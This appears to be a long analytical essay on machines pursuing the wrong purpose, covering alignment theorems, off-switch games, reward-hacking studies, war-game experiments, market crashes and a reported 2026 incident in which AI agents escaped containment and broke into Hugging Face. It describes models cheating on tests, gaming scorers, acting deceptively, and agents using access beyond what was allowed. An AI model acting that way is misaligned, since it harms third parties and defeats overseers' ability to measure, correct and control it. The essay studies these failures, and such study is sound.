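A machine's goal can go badly wrong even if it includes everything people care about, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They report an objection by the philosopher Sven Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only goals that omit something. Neth suggested also studying simpler goals that respond to every attribute. In Cross and colleagues' example of such a goal, a restaurant program values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, as its owners do. If it trades one against the other at a different rate than the owners would, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

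Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could rule out a disastrous goal. In one example, two trains approach a junction, and a controller can set two switches in four ways. People rate the four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A controller that gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1 is right about three-quarters of the outcomes and will always choose the crash. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, any test that allows some disagreement with people's ratings, however little, will pass some disastrous goal. Such a goal can match what people want almost everywhere but give its highest rating to the worst possible outcome.

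A test that samples situations at random will probably miss the spike, but a powerful machine searching for the highest score will find it. Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call the one in their proof unnatural. The theorem is therefore a reason not to treat a good test result as proof of safety, but it gives no estimate of the danger.

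*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural way for a small error to cause a large one. People often reward a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose a machine earns 100 for reaching the goal but then needs 1,000 steps to reach it again, an average of 0.1 per step. If its designer adds a reward of only 5 for each step spent at a useful halfway point, the machine earns the most by staying there forever. Someone who saves money for a purpose and ends up hoarding it makes the same mistake.

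However, optimizing a proxy harder doesn't always make it harmful. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the true goal as the measured score plus a discrepancy, and examines what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the discrepancy.

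A firm that hires whoever scores highest on an exam will get very able people if luck changes marks by only a few points and ability varies widely. But if a few candidates have stolen the answers, the very highest scores may belong mostly to cheats, and the firm would do better to hire someone with a merely good score. So a "colorful imitation" of a purpose is sometimes good enough, although Wiener wrote as though it were always dangerous in a fast machine.

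The machine's power also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless people have communicated an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But for any amount of information, some proxy makes a sufficiently limited agent useful. This resembles Wiener's remark in *God and Golem* that human weakness had protected people from their own folly. It also suggests deliberately limiting the machine, a remedy he didn't explore there.

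### A machine that is unsure of its purpose

Regular checks help only if the machine lets people act on them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine gains by leaving its off switch working. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and wait for them to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

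Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. Waiting is the best option, because a person who knows what she wants will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

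Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The robot learns about what the person wants from her decision. A robot that is certain of its goal learns nothing from that decision, so it gains nothing by waiting and does worse whenever she makes a mistake.

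In the original game, waiting costs nothing. For a fast machine this is unrealistic, since an opportunity may disappear while a person thinks. If waiting costs 1 unit, its value in the example falls from 6 to 5, and the robot should still wait. If it costs more than 6, the robot does better to switch itself off. A robot that is more confident in its plan will put up with much less delay, and with fewer human mistakes:

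| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Highest waiting cost worth paying | Highest rate of human error worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

The last column assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff and that the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans. In the noisy version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the pattern is similar. If each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 1 unit, the least confident robot will wait up to six minutes for an answer and the most confident one only 12 seconds. A person who has to answer in 12 seconds will probably make more mistakes, which gives the robot another reason not to ask.

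Wiener told people to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting one that they cannot interrupt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would instead have designers make the machine unsure of its purpose, so that it stops before it acts and gives people time to interrupt. But a machine that takes 100,000 actions an hour would need about 28 approvals a second if people had to approve every action, so it would have to decide which few to ask about. Too much doubt also makes a machine less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the machine has more options.

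The result also depends heavily on what the machine believes about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough, because a machine with the wrong prior beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction, according to a criticism by Carey reported in *The Veto Variable* (2026).

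Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises a more basic objection. The robot waits because it expects to learn something useful, but a machine might not value learning in this way. Even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. If it thinks the person's answer could mislead it, it may have reason to act without asking. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will leave its off switch working, though the objection doesn't show that machines will disable their switches.

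Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the robot makes only one decision and can learn about its goal only from the person. With another source of information, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, consulting that source, and then deciding for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many decisions, in which the machine chooses each time whether to act or ask. The machine learns from its rewards when to ask, so its willingness to accept correction depends on how well people have set up those rewards.

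*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds the possibility that each side knows something the other doesn't. A warehouse robot may know more than its supervisor about how a loaded shelf will behave, while the supervisor knows which kinds of damage matter most. When consulting each other carries a penalty, the best rule for the pair depends on both kinds of knowledge. The model gives exact answers because no decision changes the situation for the next one. Its main open problem is how to include actions with lasting effects, the kind that worried Wiener.

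## Experiments with machines that pursue the wrong purpose

The theorems about incomplete goals describe what a machine would do under certain assumptions. Researchers have also tested whether real learning machines score well on the stated measure while undermining what people wanted. They usually call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the measure's designers did not intend.

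### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to favor the ones that earn a high score. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards its points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

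The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

The mistake is subtler than the reversed sign in Samuel's "give-away" checkers, because the points system in CoastRunners looks sensible if you don't know about the lagoon. Still, anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that something was wrong, and the mistake did no harm. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

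### Programming tasks with faulty tests

The same kind of fault is harder to see when a language model writes software. Programmers check software with tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer, so passing the tests is a proxy for writing correct code.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task. The task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while the altered test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A solution that follows the written task fails such a test, so any model that passes has followed the test instead of the task.

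The researchers used 103 short problems and 349 larger repairs to real software. Each came in two versions, one with a single wrong answer in the tests and the other with tests that contradicted each other. For the larger tasks, they discarded any altered test that the code could pass when repaired correctly or left unrepaired. They told eight models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

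GPT-5, the OpenAI model that performed best in the study, cheated on 76 per cent of the larger tasks with one wrong answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with one wrong answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

These rates don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are right and an honest solution passes. They also depend heavily on what people tell the model:

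| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, larger tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
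| Option to stop and call for a person, larger tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

All these figures are for contradictory tests. The looser instructions didn't explain what to do about a faulty test. On the short problems, GPT-5 almost always did what people meant once they had spelled it out, so much of its cheating there came from unclear instructions. This is good evidence against the idea that a learning machine will pursue its score regardless of its instructions.

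Clear instructions reduced cheating much less on the larger tasks, which are closer to real programming. On those tasks, the option to stop helped the two OpenAI models far more, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved honestly.

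### Tasks with an honest solution

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) studied tasks that a model could solve either honestly or by taking a shortcut. This situation is more common than an impossible task, where a model can only cheat or fail. The tasks included searching a computer service's records and preparing data for analysis. Thaman gave 13 models 40 single tasks each, and 35 chains of up to seven tasks in which each step relied on the one before.

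The models took shortcuts on between zero per cent of tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9 per cent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Automatic rules identified the shortcuts from records of what each model did. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found that the rules had produced three false alarms and missed no shortcuts.

Closing off the shortcuts cut the rate at which models took them by 88 per cent, and the models still completed as many tasks correctly. But models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so good behaviour on easier tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones.

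In five of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), the model answered multiple-choice questions or did work other than programming. In one, it served customers and had to give each a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often when the customer was angry. In another, it was short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale.

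Human employees game their targets in much the same ways. All the leading models in the study gamed theirs at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest average rate, and the Claude models had the lowest.

Instructions helped here too. When the researchers explicitly forbade the shortcut, the rate of invalid sales fell almost to zero, though cheating on programming tests fell much less. In a data-entry setting where one task had no description, they told the models to skip any task they couldn't do. The share of runs with an invented answer then fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which still invented an answer in 7 per cent of runs.

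Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that in practice people could not write such specific prohibitions, because they would not know every shortcut. Wiener had made the same point about failsafe devices.

People may also learn little about how a model will do in one kind of work by testing it in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports results from 21 games, each with a deliberate flaw that a player could exploit. A model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another, even when the flaws were of the same general type.

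### How training supplies a purpose

In the impossible programming tasks, the instructions stated the right purpose, but many models still prioritized passing the tests. Wiener wrote as though people put a purpose into a machine once, before they start it. With a language model, this happens at least twice, first when developers train it and again when users tell it what to do. If the training rewarded passing tests, the user's instructions have to overcome a habit that the user never asked for and may not know about.

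Comparisons between related models support this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but developers then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts on 0.6 per cent of Thaman's tasks, and R1-Zero on 13.9 per cent. The samples are small. If each step in a chain counts as a task, each model attempted 180, and V3's 0.6 per cent represents a single task.

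Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs of models. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, which is consistent with developers often using programming problems for this training. But part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

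More time to think didn't solve the problem either. Every model tested cheated somewhat more at high reasoning effort than at low, though for half of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Training on faulty tests may also affect behavior unrelated to tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive in other situations and sometimes sabotaged safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to reproduce the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They trained it on 103 programming problems, rewarding it for passing incorrect tests. They also gave it hints about how to cheat, so the experiment can't show how readily a model would learn to cheat by itself.

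The researchers then measured how the model behaved in other situations. An automated auditor held conversations with it in 101 scenarios designed to bring out bad behavior. In two further scenarios, the model had the chance to blackmail someone or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The researchers combined the results into a score, with higher numbers for worse behavior.

The score rose at about the point in training when the model started cheating, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. As a further control, the researchers trained the model on the same problems with the faults repaired, and it behaved better than the models that had learned to cheat.

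The Anthropic researchers prevented most of the wider damage without preventing the cheating. During training, they told some models that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models still learned to cheat, but their scores on other tests were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The wider damage therefore seems to depend on whether a model learns to cheat against its instructions or with permission. However, when Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the study, they found no measurable benefit from giving permission.

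Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The protection had failed, though anyone relying on the model's answers would have thought it had worked.

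That matters because Wiener demanded that people be quite sure of a machine's purpose, and asking the machine is an obvious way to check. But Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and they think a larger or better-designed collection of documents might work.

### Cheating that spoils the measurement

Reward hacking can also prevent people from finding out what a machine can do. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. The test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

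GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
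| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The usual method may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Wiener wanted people's understanding of a machine to keep pace with its performance. Here the testers knew that the model had cheated, but they still couldn't measure its ability with their main test. They relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

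METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less bad behavior, since the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

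Automatic monitors could help people notice cheating sooner. Zhong and colleagues had other language models read the records of successful cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cases on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger tasks. They missed some cases because they accepted a plausible excuse.

These experiments don't test Wiener's claim about speed. The researchers could study the records for as long as they liked, and a cheating model did little harm beyond wasting computing time. Real incidents with AI agents are better evidence on that point, because people have to respond while the system is still acting.

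### Nuclear war games

Wiener feared that a machine trained on a war game would win on points and sacrifice the country. Several researchers have since put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

Each turn, both sides chose an action without knowing what the other would do. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. One side won by a knockout in 86 per cent of the games, and the side that was ahead at the end won the rest.

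The models used nuclear weapons often, but they rarely chose all-out war:

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and unauthorized actions. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen very severe actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. A critic on LessWrong objected in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that Payne included these accidents in some totals without saying so.

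Public accounts also made the results easy to misread. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. In the paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes putting forces on alert.

Accidents do less to explain why the models never made concessions. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. When losing, the models at most reduced the violence.

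The rules for winning also seem to have mattered. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. A side that is behind at the deadline loses anyway, so it has less to lose by escalating. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

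This resembles Wiener's war game, but the models did not learn their policies by playing it. They drew on their general training and on Payne's instructions to play particular leaders, one of whom he described as unpredictable. A model that acts recklessly in that role may be doing what Payne asked. To show that it had the wrong purpose, he would have to establish what the people of the imaginary country wanted and that the model had sacrificed it.

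*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses rules closer to Wiener's. Only one side has nuclear weapons, and if it launches them, it destroys its opponent and wins. The rules don't penalize destroying a country, so a model that launches may just be playing the game well. All nine models played, though several refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly about a nuclear strike. Their moves are therefore a poor guide to the advice they would give a real government.

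Even within a game, a model's choice may depend on details that should not matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It also cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis scenario, or just running it again, changed the decision. These models don't seem to have settled goals about nuclear war, which would make them less predictable than a machine that consistently follows a wrong goal.

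Other war games have given different results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which every model was prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and were surprised when the models avoided war. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

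Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

The games also leave out the part of Wiener's warning about time. Payne's simulation set deadlines in turns, not minutes, and had no officer watching who might have tried to stop a launch.

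## Cases in which automated systems outran their operators

Unlike war games, stock markets provide evidence about timing. Computers do much of the trading, exchanges record when each trade happens, and people can usually stop a program if they realise something is wrong. Investigators have studied two market failures closely enough to compare how long people took to respond with how long they had. A group of AI agents provided a third case in 2026.

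### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, took almost five months to publish an explanation, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the explanation.

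Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The manager's program was set to make up 9 per cent of all trading in the contract, regardless of price or time. According to Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of that size would usually take five hours, but the program finished it in 20 minutes.

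The instruction uses trading volume as a proxy for how much the market can absorb. If 30,000 contracts are traded in a minute, the program sells 2,700. If nervous traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth, doubling the volume to 60,000, the program sells 5,400 a minute even though there are no new buyers.

By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* in the trade publication FOW. The official findings quoted in the journalist Drum's *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) show that the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was about 9 per cent below its opening level.

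At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, more buyers appeared, and prices steadied when trading resumed. In slides for a joint meeting that May, the staffs of the SEC and CFTC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to this pause. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but a single event isn't enough to prove it.

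Nobody could have investigated the crash during a five-second pause. If the pause worked, it did so without anyone understanding what was happening, because people at the exchange had foreseen a fall of this kind and built a machine to interrupt it. The safeguard was about as fast as the trading it had to stop. The fund manager's program, however, kept selling until 2:51.

The crash meets some of Wiener's conditions. The seller presumably cared about the price, so the instruction was only an imitation of what the firm wanted. The steepest part of the fall was over before people could work out its cause. But much of the damage was reversible. Prices recovered, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades in individual stocks, though others who sold near the bottom still lost money.

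### The dispute over the cause

Not everyone accepted that one large sale caused the crash. During the investigation, FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quoted a market participant who denied that its trades had been disruptive. It said that the E-Mini had risen during its trade, and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had widened for less than one second. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a member of the CFTC, wrote that there was "no one culprit". He described a market that was already short of buyers when the program's selling shocked it.

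The program's record supports Chilton. If it had sold 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in the next five or six minutes, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices rose. Since the same program was selling under the same instruction during both the crash and the recovery, the difference must have come largely from how readily other people and programs bought. FOW reports that many active traders withdrew from the market between 2:30 and 2:45.

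The staff findings did not blame market manipulation, and Drum thought this was worse. He argued that regulators can at least watch for manipulators, but an ordinary large order is much harder to guard against. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, but his plea does not establish how much those orders affected the market that afternoon.

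Specialists with complete trading records needed months to explain a few minutes of trading, and they still disagreed afterwards. Their disagreement may matter more to Wiener's argument than which explanation is correct.

### Crashes that last less than a second

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for sudden falls and rises in single stocks that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, more than ten for every trading day.

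"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time," a 2013 paper on financial markets, argues that when a price swing is short enough, only machines can trade during it. It puts this threshold at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. A chess grandmaster needs roughly 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate, and a trader would then still have to decide what to do. Nobody can correct such a swing while it lasts, whatever controls they have.

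However, the speed of an event does not show that machines caused it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares such events in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, raises the behaviour of human traders as another possible mechanism. For example, one person could place an order large enough to use up all the waiting offers at once, making the price jump faster than anyone could react.

These events are the clearest examples on record of machines acting too fast to correct, but they are among the least alarming. When a stock falls for half a second and then recovers, only people who traded in between suffer lasting harm. Most investors didn't notice thousands of these events, which suggests that speed is not very dangerous when the damage is small and prices can recover.

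### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The trading firm Knight Capital lost far more in 45 minutes. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used an automatic system to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The system still contained an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That feature relied on a counter to stop it from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether the old feature still worked.

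In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the system's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. The new software used the same on-off signal that had once activated the old feature. Any order carrying that signal would run correctly on seven servers but set off the broken feature on the eighth.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that named the old feature. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

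After the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server. It had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares the customers already had. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. The firm lost over $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

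At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where these came from. The monitoring program was running late and did not display the account's limit. Knight also had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to make the same error as the eighth.

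Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, Knight's staff had the power to act but not the information they needed. They could have cut the system off from the market within minutes, but they didn't know they should, and acting on a wrong guess increased the loss.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account where they appeared had a limit of $2 million, which it would have passed in about a second, too soon for even an attentive person who knew the limit to enforce it. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

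Before the market opened, though, the emails gave people 89 minutes in which a repair would have cost almost nothing, about twice as long as they later took to stop the orders. The system's speed made the mistake so expensive but did not cause it. The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

Wiener's remedy, being sure of the machine's purpose, would not have helped much either, because nobody at Knight was confused about the purpose, which was to fill customers' orders and stop. The case is closer to the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", because the system had lost the instruction that would end the job. Wiener's remedy is useful only if someone also checks that the running machine still follows the intended purpose.

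In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. Knight corrected that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send out mistaken orders, so its review was too narrow to prevent the later failure.

### Trading pauses as a remedy

After the Flash Crash, exchanges adopted longer pauses. If a stock's price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange stops trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Stopping all the exchanges together matters because trouble can spread. In Chilton's account, the shock in the futures market reached other markets within minutes.

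A trading pause like this slows the machine down, which is one way to avoid the danger Wiener's sentence describes. Traders still benefit from speed on ordinary days, because the pause takes effect only when prices move too far.

However, an automatic stop has to measure the quantity that is going wrong. Knight spread its mistaken trades over 154 stocks. The SEC found only 37 in which the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for most of the trading, and those moves may have taken much longer than five minutes. A rule about sudden price changes in a single stock would therefore not have stopped most of Knight's trades. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped them almost at once, and the market access rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have such limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle, in what the SEC (2013) called its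 first enforcement action under that rule.

A pause also requires a state in which the system can wait safely. If trading stops for five minutes, buyers and sellers lose some opportunities, but little gets worse while they wait. An aircraft in flight or a country under missile attack can end up in much greater danger during a pause. Stopping a test of an AI model does even less harm than stopping a market, so one would expect people to do it readily.

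### AI agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them.

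In its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a request for other agents on a shared internal service | |
| 26 May | Used that service to reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
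| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff received a new alert and began to stop the tests |
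| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI began stopping the tests about eight days after those first commands. By then the attack was long over, and Hugging Face had detected it without OpenAI's help.

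Most of the eight days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop, so the agents' speed alone does not explain the delay. After the alert on 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin shutting the tests down. If an equally clear alert had reached them when the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, the same response might have come before the agents gained their widest access. Some harm would still have occurred, since the agents had obtained confidential information several hours earlier.

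The warnings before the attack gave people even more time. Staff who investigated the alert on 27 June found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They had a working switch and two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice the signs and to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand the messages' significance at the time. As at Knight, different people had parts of the necessary information, and nobody put them together.

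*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 7 and 13 July. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through them. Nobody could have followed the discussion as it happened without an automatic monitor.

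The agents also had the wrong purpose, in Wiener's sense. OpenAI wanted to know whether they could solve the security tasks by themselves. The agents tried to pass the tests any way they could, including by finding the answers at Hugging Face, which made this reward hacking with real victims. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's experience, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round an obstacle in ways nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any of the tasks within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it.

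Of these cases, this one matches Wiener's sentence most closely, since it combined a wrong purpose, fast action and late information. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but the harm was partly irrevocable because nobody can undo the copying of four private collections of its code. However, Wiener limited his warning to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with, and here people could have done so for weeks beforehand.

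The evidence on those earlier weeks is weaker than the evidence on the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, who spent six days at its offices, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of who saw which warning in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which missed them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The same reader pointed to an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, so the agents did not all pursue the wrong purpose to the same degree.

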